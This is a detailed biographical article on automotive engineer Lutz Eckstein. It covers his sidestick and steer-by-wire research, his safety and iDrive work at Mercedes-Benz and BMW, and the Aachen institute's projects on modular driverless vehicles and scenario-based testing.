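# Lutz Eckstein: career from the car industry to head of the Institute for Automotive Engineering in Aachen

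## Studies in Stuttgart and a doctorate on joystick-like car controls

Lutz Eckstein (born 1969) is a German automotive engineer who has headed the Institute for Automotive Engineering (Institut für Kraftfahrzeuge, ika) in Aachen since January 2010. The institute is part of RWTH Aachen University, one of Germany's largest technical universities, and works on most aspects of road vehicles, from suspensions and batteries to driver behaviour. Since 2023, Eckstein has also been president of the Association of German Engineers (Verein Deutscher Ingenieure, VDI), which represents the profession in public and publishes technical guidelines for industry.

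Eckstein became a professor after 15 years in the car industry, according to the Aachen Engineering Award's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Lutz Eckstein*. This path is common in German engineering. A chair often comes with an institute to run, and much of an institute's work consists of joint projects with companies, so faculties like candidates who have already led development work. Many engineers also earn their doctorate, the Dr.-Ing. (Doktor-Ingenieur), while working for a company. Rau (2007), in *Koordination aktiver Fahrwerk-Regelsysteme zur Beeinflussung der Querdynamik mittels Verspannungslenkung*, describes doing the research at the carmaker DaimlerChrysler for a doctorate from the University of Stuttgart. Eckstein had taken much the same route some years earlier.

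He studied mechanical engineering at Stuttgart. The CV on his institute's website, ika's *Univ.-Prof. Dr.-Ing. Lutz Eckstein*, lists him as a scholar of the German National Academic Foundation in 1993. The foundation supports a small share of German students, chosen for their ability. In 1995 he finished his diploma (Dipl.-Ing., roughly a master's degree) in automotive engineering, received the university's Artur Fischer prize, and joined the vehicle research division of Daimler-Benz as a research assistant. He left research in 1999 to test vehicle dynamics for Mercedes-Benz cars, and Stuttgart awarded him the doctorate in 2000.

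### Steering without a shaft

The doctorate was about the human-machine interface (HMI), the controls and displays through which a driver and a car exchange commands and information. The HMI includes the steering wheel, pedals, warning tones and on-screen menus.

In an ordinary car, the steering wheel turns a shaft, which moves a rack that swings the front wheels left or right. An electric motor usually helps, but if it fails, the driver can still steer through the shaft with more effort. Steer-by-wire removes the shaft. A sensor measures what the driver does, a computer calculates an angle, and a motor turns the road wheels. Eckstein (2016), in *Future Trends for Automotive Steering Systems*, adds that a second motor can give the driver the resistance that used to come from the road through the shaft.

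Without a steering shaft, the control no longer has to be a wheel. The other advantages Eckstein lists are a freely chosen steering ratio, better crash protection because there is no steering column in front of the driver, and simpler assembly, with less difference between left- and right-hand-drive cars. He was writing in the engineering journal of JTEKT, which makes steering systems, but he discusses the objections at some length.

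### The thesis and how an active sidestick works

The VDI's publishing house printed the thesis in 2001 under a title that translates as "Development and testing of a control concept and of algorithms for driving a motor vehicle with active sidesticks". A sidestick is a joystick-like control beside the driver. The idea comes from aviation, where pilots use one to fly the Airbus A320. "Active" means that motors in the stick push back on the driver's hand.

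Testing of the concept began well before Eckstein received his doctorate, and in 1997 he presented a paper in Bologna on trials in the Daimler-Benz driving simulator. Later researchers have mostly drawn on his concept rather than his experimental results. For example, *Evaluation zweier Bedienkonzepte zur Steuerung eines Fahrzeugs mit drei Bewegungsfreiheitsgraden* (Weber, Panzirsch and colleagues, 2011) cites the thesis as an early example of stick control in cars but gives no figures from its experiments. The mechanism is easiest to understand from the patents and hardware the same company produced in those years.

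In June 1996, about a year after he joined the company, Eckstein and his colleague Werner Reichelt applied for a German patent on a control that rises from beside the seat cushion and ends in a handle. The driver moves the handle sideways to steer and lengthways to control speed, so the car needs no steering wheel, accelerator pedal or brake pedal. In the usual layout, pushing the handle forward speeds the car up and pulling it back slows it down. Weber and colleagues consider this an ergonomic advantage over pedals, which the driver pushes forward both to accelerate and to brake. The driver also saves the time it takes to move a foot from one pedal to the other.

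A second patent, *Operating element arrangement for controlling motor vehicle longitudinal and transverse movements* (Eckstein and Reichelt, 1999), keeps a foot-operated brake alongside the hand control, so the two men were not committed to controlling the car entirely by hand.

What happens between the hand and the road wheels is a loop. Zeilinger (2005), in *Aktive haptische Bedienelemente zur Interaktion mit Fahrerinformationssystemen*, a thesis written at DaimlerChrysler, sets out the general principle:

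1. The driver moves the stick, and sensors in its joints measure its position and speed.
2. A computer uses these values to calculate commands for the electric motors in the stick.
3. The motors produce a force, the hand feels it, and the driver corrects the movement.

In a steer-by-wire car, the same measurements also set the angle of the road wheels. The loop has to run fast because, according to Zeilinger, people feel the force as continuous above roughly 300 updates a second. DaimlerChrysler's own sidestick tilted 20 degrees each way. It worked with forces of up to 300 newtons at the hand rest, about the weight of 30 kilograms, while force-feedback joysticks for computer games reached 5 to 10 newtons.

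Designers can also reverse the control loop, using force as the input and position as the feedback. Dankert, Dreyer and Eckstein (2017), in *Intelligent and Safe Components for Steer-by-wire Control*, describe sticks of this kind for a later Aachen research car. The stick measures how hard the driver presses, and an electric motor then moves it to show the resulting steering angle, which the driver feels through the position of the hand.

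The hardest part is probably the mapping from stick to wheels, because no single ratio works at all speeds. Textbook vehicle dynamics shows why. If the tyres roll without slipping sideways, a car with wheelbase L whose front wheels stand at a small angle δ (in radians) has a sideways acceleration of

a = v² × δ / L

where v is the speed. Take a wheelbase of 3 metres and a wheel angle of one degree. At 36 km/h the sideways acceleration is about 0.6 m/s², a gentle bend. At 144 km/h it is sixteen times as large, about 9.3 m/s², which is close to the limit of grip on a dry road. (Real tyres do slip, which lowers the second figure, but the trend holds.)

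A steering wheel works for both parking and motorway driving because it can turn a long way. The driver turns it by something like 15 degrees for each degree at the road wheels. A stick with 20 degrees of travel can't use such a high ratio. If those 20 degrees must turn the road wheels by 35 degrees for parking, then at a fixed ratio, moving the stick a little over half a degree would bring the car near the limit on a motorway. The software therefore has to make the car respond less to the stick as speed rises.

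A Daimler-Benz patent, *Control element arrangement for controlling the steering angle of a motor vehicle*, describes a counterforce that grows with both the steering angle and the movement of the vehicle, so a large steering input at speed takes deliberate effort.

Mercedes put control sticks in cars that the public could see. The F200 concept car of 1996 had them in place of a wheel and pedals. A working test car based on the SL roadster followed two years later, and The Drive's *Did You Know Mercedes-Benz Tested a Joystick Control System* describes how its driver could steer, accelerate, sound the horn and work the indicators from two sticks. Zeilinger adds that the company also put prototype sticks in an Actros, a heavy truck. Eckstein was researching sidesticks at Daimler-Benz at the time. His patents and thesis show that he worked on the control concept, but they don't establish that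 he designed either car.

### SpeedE and the trials in Aachen

Eckstein returned to joystick-like controls soon after he took over ika. By his own account, he initiated SpeedE, an electric research car, in 2011. The Hans Hermann Voss Foundation funded it, and the partners included Mercedes-AMG, the seat maker Recaro and thyssenkrupp, according to ika's *SpeedE*. The team showed a mock-up of the stick steering at the Aachen Colloquium, an annual engineering conference, in October 2012. Eckstein wrote the accompanying paper, *Potentials and Challenges for the Application of Active Sidesticks*, with four others (Klein, Mihailescu and colleagues, 2012). The team had a fully functional vehicle in 2015 and finished its exterior in 2016.

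SpeedE has a stick on each side of the driver's seat and a separate steering motor for each front wheel. For parking, one front wheel can turn by 90 degrees and the other by 60, so the car pivots around its inside rear wheel. In a slow turn, the front wheels should be at different angles so that both roll freely. In a fast bend, the outer tyre carries more load and should work at a larger slip angle than the inner one. Eckstein explains that a mechanical linkage can only compromise between these requirements, while separate motors can adjust the wheel angles to suit each kind of turn.

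Between May and October 2019, ika, its affiliated engineering company fka and the supplier BCS Automotive Interface Solutions compared sidesticks with a conventional steering wheel in real traffic. They measured acceptance, usability and driving performance. ika's *Evaluation Of Active Sidesticks As Alternative Controls In Real Traffic* reports high usability for the sticks and no difference in acceptance. Participants liked how little they had to move their hands. The wheel did marginally better on the objective driving data.

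This is encouraging, but it falls short of the "proven" potential ika claims. The institute does not state how many people took part, and a small trial can easily miss a real difference in acceptance. The institute also had an industrial partner with an interest in new controls.

The most recent Aachen work is Lotte Marie Saupp's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation alternativer Lenksysteme am Beispiel von Drivesticks* (2025). The 228-page thesis evaluates alternative steering controls, using "drivesticks" as the example. Saupp took her oral examination in February 2025. The thesis is linked to both ika and the university's health psychology group, and the library classes it as psychology. The university's catalogue has no abstract of the findings. Eckstein's own thesis, a quarter of a century earlier, dealt with algorithms as well as the control concept, while Saupp's is at least partly a psychological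 study.

### Habit, fine control and failure

Habit is the obvious objection, since nearly every driver has learned on a wheel, but the evidence is fairly favourable to the stick. Weber and colleagues summarise a review of eight studies in which stick drivers did at least as well as wheel drivers at a similar workload, though most had little or no practice with sticks. In a Dutch experiment, *Vehicle steering by side stick*, researchers used a real test vehicle and imitated conventional steering in software. They varied three of the seven parameters that describe how the stick feels, had people drive three manoeuvres, and found that performance with the stick could be at least as good as with the wheel. Set trials like these can't show how someone with thirty years at the wheel reacts in a sudden emergency.

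It is less clear how precisely drivers can control a car with sticks at high speed. People in a high-speed simulator test enjoyed the sticks and found them usable, but they felt safer and less stressed with the wheel and held their path slightly better with it. The steering supplier thyssenkrupp, which has compared several alternative controls, found the joystick the easiest to control in highly dynamic manoeuvres. However, thyssenkrupp's *alternative controls in steer by wire vehicles* mentions a problem at low speed, where the vehicle responded strongly to steering inputs. These results differ, as one might expect if much depends on how the engineers tune the mapping. ika recommends varying those settings in future studies.

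Another problem is unintended inputs, which tuning alone may not prevent. When a driver pulls the stick back to brake, the braking throws the driver forward, which is the direction for more speed. Weber and colleagues noted in 2011 that nobody had systematically studied such inputs, for example in an emergency stop. With a foot brake, as in the second of Eckstein's patents with Reichelt, the driver would not brake by hand, but sideways forces in a bend could still disturb the steering.

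Electronic failure is another problem. A mechanical part usually shows wear before it breaks, but an electronic system can stop without warning, and without a steering shaft the driver has no mechanical backup. The standard solution is to double or triple the critical parts. Eckstein objects that this adds cost and weight and takes up much of the space that steer-by-wire saves. He accepts that power supply and communication need independent backups, but wants engineers to assess the other parts case by case.

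For SpeedE, the engineers defined safety by how far the car strays sideways from its path rather than by the error in the steering angle. This gives them more ways to respond to a fault. If one front wheel steers wrongly, the other steers against it, and the two rear motors drive their wheels with different force to help keep the car on its path. The car therefore needs no spare steering motor. The scheme is clever and well suited to a research car, but Eckstein does not report how it performed in failure tests.

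### Steer-by-wire in production cars in 2026

Carmakers have been slow to adopt the electronics and have not adopted the stick. Infiniti sold the first production car with steer-by-wire, the Q50, about a decade ago. The car kept a steering column with a clutch that closed if the electronics failed. Keeping the column cancelled the savings in space and assembly, but the electronics could still filter out vibration from the road, which Infiniti gave as the main benefit. Auto Express's view that the column made the system essentially pointless therefore seems too harsh.

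By 2026 only a handful of vehicles, including Tesla's Cybertruck, had no physical link between steering wheel and road wheels, according to Consumer Reports. In April 2026 Mercedes-Benz announced steer-by-wire as an option for its EQS electric saloon, and said it would be the first German manufacturer to offer it in a production car. Mercedes-Benz's *Pioneering spirit reloaded* (2026) reports more than a million test kilometres and describes two separate signal paths. If both fail, the car can still steer through its rear axle and by braking individual wheels, which Autocar's *Driven* describes as a last resort for bringing it to a safe stop. SpeedE's engineers had similarly relied on the rest of the car to make up for a steering fault, though nothing indicates that Mercedes took the idea from Aachen.

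Auto Express finds that the feel of steer-by-wire systems is still often inconsistent as speed and conditions change, so the mapping problem remains even with a steering wheel. The steer-by-wire EQS has a flattened steering wheel, and Mercedes-Benz still offers conventional electric steering for buyers who prefer it. In 2016, Eckstein thought the steering wheel was highly unlikely to be replaced in the short or medium term, and that it could be replaced in the long run only once cars do most of the driving themselves.

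## Safety systems at Mercedes-Benz and controls at BMW, 1999 to 2009

The job that Eckstein took at Mercedes-Benz on leaving research in 1999, as a vehicle dynamics test engineer, lasted until 2001, according to ika. Engineers in this job drive prototypes through manoeuvres such as sudden lane changes, and adjust the suspension, steering and electronics until the car responds predictably. From 2001 to 2004 he was manager for active safety and driver assistance systems, and in 2003 and 2004 he was also project director for integrated safety. In 2005 he went to BMW, where he ran HMI and human factors until 2009. (Human factors is the study of what people can see, remember and do when they use a machine.)

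ika gives two dates for the start of his time at the Stuttgart company. The CV has him at Daimler-Benz from 1995, while the press release about his appointment, ika's *Prof. Eckstein neuer Leiter des Instituts für Kraftfahrzeuge der RWTH Aachen University* (2009), has him at DaimlerChrysler from 1998 to 2004. The likely explanation is that DaimlerChrysler did not exist before 1998, when Daimler-Benz merged with the American carmaker Chrysler. The release is more specific about his last duties there. He led a team working on the interaction between drivers and control systems, and a "project house", a group drawn from several departments, that was to link active and passive safety.

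### Linking active and passive safety

Active safety systems help a driver avoid a crash. Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so the driver can still steer while braking hard, and electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to correct a skid. Passive safety systems protect people in a crash, and include seat belts, airbags and a car body designed to crumple in certain places.

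For a long time, active and passive safety systems worked largely separately. Stability control might detect a skid well before an impact, but the airbags and belt tensioners responded only to the impact itself. According to Road & Travel, Mercedes-Benz researchers found that skidding, emergency braking or a sudden evasive manoeuvre came before about two-thirds of accidents. In those cases the car has some warning, sometimes several seconds, and linking active and passive safety means using that time to prepare the occupants.

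Mercedes-Benz's PRE-SAFE uses sensors that the car already has for stability control and brake assistance. At speeds above 30 km/h, it monitors the car's movement and the driver's use of the steering, accelerator and brake. If these point to an emergency, electric motors take the slack out of the seat belts and move powered seats into a better position. If the car is also rotating or sliding sideways, the system closes the windows and sunroof. Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz PRE-SAFE®* (2010), an assessment by the European crash-testing programme, explains that all of these actions are reversible. If the driver avoids the crash, the belts loosen again. A conventional belt tensioner uses a small explosive charge and works only once, so it can't be triggered when a crash is only suspected.

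Euro NCAP estimates that PRE-SAFE could provide some protection in nearly five percent of casualties in accidents involving a passenger vehicle. If every car had the system, that would be about 55,000 injuries a year in the European Union. This figure counts every case in which the system would help at all, including those where an injury would still occur. Much of the evidence came from the manufacturer's own accident research.

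The system infers danger partly from the driver's reactions, so it doesn't help a driver who never sees the crash coming. Mercedes-Benz states that it later added automatic braking, partial in 2006 and full in 2009. Eckstein was at BMW by then.

He managed active safety when PRE-SAFE went on sale, which does not establish that he invented it. Mercedes-Benz's *Dieci anni di PRE-SAFE®* dates the launch, in the S-Class saloon, to autumn 2002, and he became project director for integrated safety only in 2003. Neither ika's CV of him nor its release mentions PRE-SAFE. The system is an example of the work in his field at the time, and he may have worked on its successors.

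### A radio warning, and how many patents

A patent from the same years does bear his name, and it deals with dangers the driver can't yet see. Eckstein, Entenmann and colleagues (2008), in *Device and method for radio-based danger warning*, describe cars that warn each other by radio over about a kilometre. When a driver switches on the hazard lights, the car sends out its speed, its recent positions and the type of hazard. A car that receives the message first estimates whether the sender is on the road ahead. It then works out how much time is left:

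t = d / Δv

where d is the distance between the cars and Δv is the speed at which the gap is closing. Suppose a driver at 130 km/h is approaching a car that has broken down. A kilometre away, the driver has about 28 seconds, and at 200 metres between five and six. If the car ahead is instead moving at 80 km/h, the same 200 metres leaves about 14 seconds. Earlier systems had already used the difference in speed. The inventors' point is that neither distance nor speed alone determines how urgent a warning is, whereas the time left does, and drivers judge danger in much the same way.

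Much of the patent covers when not to warn the driver. The car gives no warning if the driver is going slowly enough to see the hazard in time or is already braking hard enough. If it has just given a warning, it can treat the next one as less urgent, because the driver is probably still alert. A mild warning is a spoken message with the approximate distance, and an urgent one tells the driver to react quickly. The screen only keeps the information available for a driver who wants to check it. The inventors chose speech to keep the driver's eyes on the road, which was also the central concern of Eckstein's next job.

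DaimlerChrysler kept working on the idea after Eckstein left. Autocar Pro's *Friend in deed* (2007) reports a field test in which the company and its partners equipped five cars with radio links for warnings of this kind. It is unclear whether those cars used the patent's timing rule. The patent has eight inventors, including Werner Reichelt, Eckstein's partner on the sidestick patents. They are listed alphabetically, so Eckstein's place at the top does not indicate how much he contributed.

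ika credits him with "über 80 Patente und Offenlegungsschriften", meaning over 80 patents and published applications. Far fewer granted patents are easy to count. The patent directory Trea, on its page *Lutz Eckstein*, lists 11 granted US patents, ten on steering or speed controls and one on the danger warning. It also has three published US applications, one of which became the danger-warning patent. Of the other two, one is a sister application on radio warnings. The other, *Method For Operating a Vehicle Having A Collision Avoidance System*, describes a car that sets itself a new path when another road user comes too close from the side.

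That makes 13 separate US filings, compared with more than 80 documents. The two figures are compatible because one invention can produce separate documents in Germany, the United States, Japan and at the European Patent Office. The German patent office also publishes an application, called an *Offenlegungsschrift*, whether or not it later grants a patent. The number of inventions may therefore be smaller than 80. The directory lists him under Stuttgart, so it may also miss later patents. All the US filings it lists belong to DaimlerChrysler, and most come from his sidestick period.

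### The trouble with the first iDrive

At BMW, Eckstein headed the department responsible for displays, controls and ergonomics in all BMW, MINI and Rolls-Royce cars. BMW already had a famous problem in this area with iDrive, which it had launched in 2001 in the 7 Series, its largest saloon. Until then, a new function had usually required another button. iDrive replaced many of the buttons with a single rotary controller between the front seats and a screen in the middle of the dashboard. BMW's brochure advertised quick access to over 700 settings.

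*The New BMW 7 Series* (Niedermaier, Durach and colleagues, 2008), a conference paper that Eckstein co-wrote, explains the idea as two separations: driving functions from comfort functions such as music, and displays from controls. The screen can then sit high up, close to the driver's view of the road, while the controller sits low down, where the driver can find it by touch. BMW engineers showed the enthusiast site BimmerFile a simple check for the position of controls: if a properly seated driver has to lift a shoulder from the seat to reach something, the design is not optimal (*An inside look at how BMW is making iDrive better*, 2011).

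Most of the complaints were about the menus. According to BimmerFile, drivers found them confusing and could not tell where functions were, and many people thought dozens of buttons would have been simpler. Hofbauer (2026), the editor of the Austrian magazine Autorevue, admits in the column *Kommentar* to having thought at first that the controller was impractical nonsense.

BMW had also done usability work on the first generation of iDrive. *Usability engineering bei der entwicklung von iDrive*, a journal article from 2002, describes the steps its developers took to combine more functions with safe and comfortable use. The system still annoyed many customers, so the tests of the second generation are not enough to show that customers were satisfied with it.

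### Testing the second generation

BMW began work on a successor in 2002, three years before Eckstein arrived, and launched it in autumn 2008. According to Pitblado's *BMW iDrive*, a BMW press release, the company started with four candidate concepts and tested them with about 500 people at four locations in Europe, America and Asia, using mobile driving simulators, cockpit models and two concept cars. BimmerFile describes three rounds. The first cut the four concepts to two, the second left one, and the third tested that one on real roads.

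One of the methods was the lane-change test, which measures how much a second task disturbs driving. In its standard form, a person drives at constant speed on a simulated three-lane road, and signs show which lane to move into. Researchers calculate how far the car deviates sideways from an ideal path on average. BMW had people change lanes first without a second task and then while entering a destination in the navigation system. By this measure, the concept with the smallest increase in deviation distracts the driver least.

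The occlusion method examines something else, namely whether a task survives interruption. Drivers can't look at a screen for ten seconds at a stretch. They glance, look back at the road and glance again. To imitate this, the participant wears goggles that turn opaque at intervals, as in the laboratory equipment shown in TU Chemnitz's *Occlusion Method*. Under the international standard for the method, the goggles are typically open for 1.5 seconds and closed for 1.5 seconds. Researchers then calculate a ratio:

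R = total time with open goggles / time for the same task with free sight

Suppose a task takes 9 seconds with an unobstructed view. If a participant in goggles finishes it after five open periods, or 7.5 seconds of vision, R is about 0.83, so the person did part of the task while the goggles were closed. If it takes seven periods, or 10.5 seconds, R is about 1.17, and the person probably lost their place each time the goggles closed and had to find it again. A long task can still take up a lot of the driver's attention even if its R is low.

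Pitblado reports that users of the new iDrive could split tasks such as choosing music into small steps that needed only very brief glances. They could do some things, such as switching between radio stations, without looking at the controls. This is partly because drivers can feel each movement of the controller as they turn it to scroll through a list, press it to select and tip it sideways to change menu level. BMW also added four keys that lead directly to the CD, radio, telephone and navigation menus, and eight buttons on which drivers can store any menu item. Both additions address the old complaint, because drivers no longer have to remember the route to a function they use every day.

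Five hundred participants is a lot for a usability study, and the methods are recognised, but BMW was testing its own product, and Pitblado gives no scores, error margins or breakdown of who tried which concept. The two papers Eckstein co-wrote aren't independent either. The 2008 paper presents the development process, which mixed market research and usability tests, and all five authors worked for BMW. Four of them also wrote *The New BMW iDrive* (Niedermaier, Durach and colleagues, 2009), which covers the methods BMW used to ensure that the system was easy to use.

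A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested an early prototype with American users of different ages, education and experience with technology (Reimer, Niedermaier and colleagues, 2010, *A Methodology for Evaluating Multiple Aspects of Learnability*). The study involved people from outside the company, but it was not independent, because Bernhard Niedermaier, who co-wrote the paper, was Eckstein's colleague and co-author at BMW. The study was also meant to help the designers improve the prototype, so it can't show how well the finished system worked.

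A review by the car site Edmunds is better evidence, because the reviewer had nothing to gain. The review, which a Lexus owners' forum reposted as *edmunds... Has iDrive Finally Become Useful?*, said BMW had turned iDrive from "the butt of automotive jokes into a useful tool". The reviewer considered the new keys around the controller the least of the improvements. This is one opinion, but it fits BMW's account that the menus had improved.

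Eckstein ran the responsible department for the second half of the project and helped present the result to other engineers. He did not start the project, and Niedermaier is the first author of both papers. According to BimmerFile, Niedermaier was in charge of the human interface at BMW in 2011. It seems fair to say that the second iDrive came out under Eckstein's leadership, but not that it was his design.

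### Dial or touchscreen

BMW also used the occlusion results to defend its choice of a rotary controller over a touchscreen. The reasoning is plausible, because drivers can't feel their way around a flat screen and have to look to hit the right spot. A touchscreen also has to be within reach, which limits how high and how far away it can be. But according to Pitblado, BMW compared its system with those of other manufacturers, which would have differed in their menus as well as their controls. The results therefore support the new iDrive as a whole better than they support the dial. A fair test of the dial would have needed the same menus with both kinds of input.

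BMW has since dropped the rotary controller from its new generation of cars, the Neue Klasse. Their Panoramic iDrive system, presented in January 2025, uses a touchscreen near the steering wheel, voice commands and buttons on the wheel. Hyde (2025), in *Rotary BMW iDrive controller is officially dead*, reports that BMW based the decision on data from more than a million drivers, who were using the dial less every year. BMW's Joern Freyer added that apps such as Spotify are designed for touch and awkward to operate with a knob. BMW told BMWBlog that the dial had forced everything into lists, and that in many markets people used it mainly when parked.

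These reasons concern what people use and what software developers build, and none of them contradicts the claim that a dial takes the driver's eyes off the road less. For example, the columnist Hofbauer was delighted with the controller on returning to a BMW that had one, but three days later was mostly using the touchscreen because it was faster. Speed and habit can easily outweigh safety here, since drivers notice a slow menu on every trip but hardly ever notice the extra second of looking away.

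One detail in Hyde's report even favours the 2008 argument: drivers on German autobahns still prefer the dial. At high speed a glance away from the road costs the most distance, so this is where one would expect a control that works by feel to be worth having. (It also sits oddly with the claim that people used it mainly when parked, though the two statements may refer to different markets.)

Recent research gives some reason for concern about touchscreens. Frank (2026), in *Hey! Pay Attention! Drivers Find Multitasking Tough When Using Touchscreens, Says Study*, reports a University of Washington study in which drivers using touchscreens weaved 41.9% more and worked through the screens at least 58% more slowly. These figures measure how much performance drops when people do a task on a screen while driving, but they don't show that a dial would have done better.

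Julich (2025), in *New BMW Panoramic iDrive revolutionises vehicle operation*, describes driving information projected along the bottom of the windscreen and raised buttons on the steering wheel that drivers can find by touch. BMW thus kept the high display and some controls that work without looking, but the driver's hand now stays on the wheel. The studies for this system involved about 3,000 customers, six times as many as for the 2008 system. BMW's earlier research had supported the dial, which the new system no longer has. Stephan Durach, who wrote both iDrive papers with Eckstein, now speaks for the new system, and Motor1's *After Trying BMW's New iDrive, People Don't Want The Rotary Dial Back* reports his view that drivers won't miss the dial.

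In November 2026, a BMW manager named climate controls and steering-wheel buttons, but not the rotary controller, as physical controls that could return if enough customers ask, as Padeanu reports in *BMW Isn't Saying No To More Physical Controls*.

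## Head of the Aachen institute since 2010: its research and its work on automated driving

RWTH Aachen University made Eckstein a professor in October 2009, and he took over ika on 1 January 2010. His predecessor, Stefan Gies, had left to run passenger-car chassis development for the Volkswagen group, as ika announced at the time. At an inaugural colloquium that June, Eckstein discussed the future of the car with more than 300 guests from industry and research, according to ika's *Press releases* for 2010.

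ika's *History of the Institute* begins in 1902, when Professor R. Lutz founded automotive engineering as a subject at Aachen. The institute lost its entire facility in 1944, moved into a former cloth factory in 1957 and opened its own test track in 1989. It has been in its present building, on an extension of the campus, since 1995. Eckstein is the eighth professor on its list of heads. Gies stayed for about three years, while two earlier heads, E. Essers and J. Helling, each led the institute for more than twenty.

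### Staff, facilities and research fields

ika's *From automation to collaboration* (2026) gives a staff of about 120, plus more than 80 student assistants. Around 100 student research projects are under way at any time. The money comes from public programmes at European, federal and state level and from joint work with carmakers and suppliers. The institute has test benches for batteries, tyres, suspensions and drives, a crash facility for complete vehicles, and test tracks.

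In 2016 it opened a large driving simulator in a building of its own. Simulators of this kind move the cabin, so the driver feels the car accelerate as well as seeing it. The cabin soon runs out of room, so for longer accelerations engineers usually tilt it slowly while the picture stays level. Part of gravity then pushes the driver back into the seat:

a = g × sin θ

where g is 9.81 m/s² and θ is the angle of tilt. About six degrees feels like a steady acceleration of 1 m/s². The illusion works for gentle driving but is harder to keep up in violent manoeuvres, so a simulator complements a test track and can't fully replace it.

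In 2019 ika reorganised itself into six research areas. Its website now lists seven fields, and ika's *Press releases* for 2024 and those for 2026 give examples of the work:

- **Automotive design:** the shape and appearance of vehicles.
- **Vehicle concepts and HMI:** the layout of whole vehicles and their controls, including the sidesticks.
- **Vehicle structures:** bodies that are light but still protect people in a crash.
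- **Vehicle dynamics and acoustics:** tyres, suspension, steering and noise. One recent project produced a tool that lets planners hear the traffic noise of a street before anyone builds it.
- **Energy and powertrain systems:** batteries, motors and charging. With another Aachen chair and the manufacturer DAF, ika converted two electric trucks to charge from an overhead line while driving.
- **Vehicle intelligence and automated driving:** the software and sensors with which a car drives itself, and methods for testing them.
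- **Traffic psychology and acceptance:** how people behave in traffic and whether they trust the technology.

The institute includes psychologists, which is fairly unusual in engineering. In March 2025 the university announced a junior professorship in automotive software architectures, which ika called its second interdisciplinary addition after traffic psychology.

### UNICARagil: dividing a car into modules

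Eckstein coordinated UNICARagil, a project to design driverless vehicles from scratch, which ran from 2018 to 2023. The federal research ministry paid more than 20 million euros towards it. Eight universities and nine companies presented the results, according to ika's *Over 120 years of research and development*. The universities included Braunschweig, Darmstadt, Munich and Stuttgart.

The project was a response to how car electronics had grown. For decades, manufacturers added a control unit for each new function, often with software from a different supplier. A modern car can have dozens of these units, and changing one may mean changing several others. The UNICARagil teams split the vehicle into modules with agreed connections between them, so engineers could replace one module without changing the others.

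Each wheel belonged to a dynamics module with its own drive, brake and steering. The wheels could turn by up to 90 degrees, which let the vehicle move sideways into a parking space. The earlier SpeedE had separate steering motors only at the front. Sensor modules at the four corners of the body each produced a picture of the surroundings, and the central software combined the four.

The teams divided the computing into three levels, with names from the nervous system:

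1. The "cerebrum" interprets the sensor data and plans a path.
2. The "brainstem" keeps the vehicle on that path. It also holds a second path that leads to a safe stop, which the vehicle follows if the cerebrum fails.
3. The "spinal cord" turns the desired movement into commands for the individual wheels.

The software consisted of services, small programs that offer or use one kind of information in a fixed format. For example, a path planner can take its list of obstacles from any service that supplies one in the agreed format, whether the data come from the car's own sensors or from a roadside camera. A coordinating program connects the services while the vehicle is running, whereas a conventional car has most of its connections fixed at the factory.

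The partners built four vehicles from a common kit of parts: a taxi, a family vehicle, a shuttle and a delivery van. On 11 May 2023 they presented them as fully driverless prototypes and said they showed how a driverless vehicle can drive safely in mixed traffic. That claim seems too strong for a presentation of prototypes. The vehicles are good evidence that several universities can build parts separately and make them work together, which is hard. But modules that each work correctly can still fail in combination, and there are more combinations to check when a car's software connects itself on the road.

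In October 2024 ika showed a prototype that fits both the motor and the steering inside the wheel rim, which leaves more room in the car for the battery.

### autotech.agil and a test car called Karl

The successor project, autotech.agil, extended the same approach beyond the vehicle. Its federal funding was almost 25 million euros, according to ika's *Press releases* for 2023. A paper on the project by van Kempen, Eckstein and colleagues (2023) describes a system that also includes roadside sensors, control centres and cloud computers. More carmakers and suppliers joined, partly because an architecture that only universities use would have little effect on the cars people buy.

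One idea in the paper is to attach a measure of quality to the information that services exchange. For example, a roadside camera might report a cyclist's position and how uncertain that position is. If the uncertainty is high, the receiving car can slow down, whereas without the measure it would have to either trust the report or ignore it.

The project ended with a public event on 11 September 2025 at the Aldenhoven Testing Center, a proving ground near Aachen where the operators control the other traffic. According to ika's *Press releases* for 2025, the event included live demonstrations of connected and automated driving, a technical exhibition and talks, and more than 100 experts presented their work.

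In September 2026 the Federal Motor Transport Authority allowed ika to test its autonomous research car, Karl, on public roads in Germany, the Belgian broadcaster BRF reports in *RWTH Aachen darf autonom fahrendes Auto auf Straßen testen* (2026). Karl could in theory drive with nobody on board, but a person always sits at the wheel during tests. According to BRF, only three German universities have such a permit.

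### Why counting miles is not enough

The obvious way to find out whether an automated car is safe is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. The trouble is that serious crashes are rare. Suppose a car drives n miles without a fatal crash. To be 95 percent confident that its rate of fatal crashes is below r per mile, the distance has to be at least

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, applied this to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that an automated car would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death just to show that it is no worse than the average human driver. A major software update would weaken that result, because the car on sale would no longer be quite the one tested.

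Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has now reached distances like these. It passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025 and can compare its rates of less severe crashes with those of human drivers. But it collected those miles by carrying passengers, and a manufacturer that wants approval for a new system needs evidence before the fleet exists. Scenario-based testing is meant to provide that evidence.

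### From a cut-in to a thousand test cases

Scenario-based testing starts from the observation that most miles are uneventful. Instead of waiting for difficult situations, engineers describe them, vary them systematically and run them in simulation, with a smaller number on a test track. The usual division into three levels comes from Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) at Braunschweig, not from Aachen:

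1. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "a car cuts in ahead of the test car on a motorway".
2. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range.
3. A concrete scenario picks one value for each parameter, which makes it a test that a computer can run.

The description has to cover more than the cars. Scholtes and colleagues (2021), again with Eckstein as a co-author, divide it into six layers: the road, the structures beside it, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, the weather and light, and digital information such as radio messages. The layers are mainly a checklist to help two teams describing the same junction cover the same things.

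Here is an example with invented numbers. The test car is driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 25 m/s. The gap closes at 5 m/s, so if neither car changes speed, the time to collision is

20 / 5 = 4 seconds

The test car must slow by 5 m/s within 20 metres of closing distance. If it brakes at once, it needs a deceleration of 5² / (2 × 20), or about 0.6 m/s², which passengers would barely notice.

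If the other car cuts in only 5 metres ahead, at 20 m/s, the time to collision drops to half a second. The necessary deceleration rises to 10 m/s² from the first instant, which is around the limit of grip on a dry road. With any realistic delay, braking alone can't prevent the crash.

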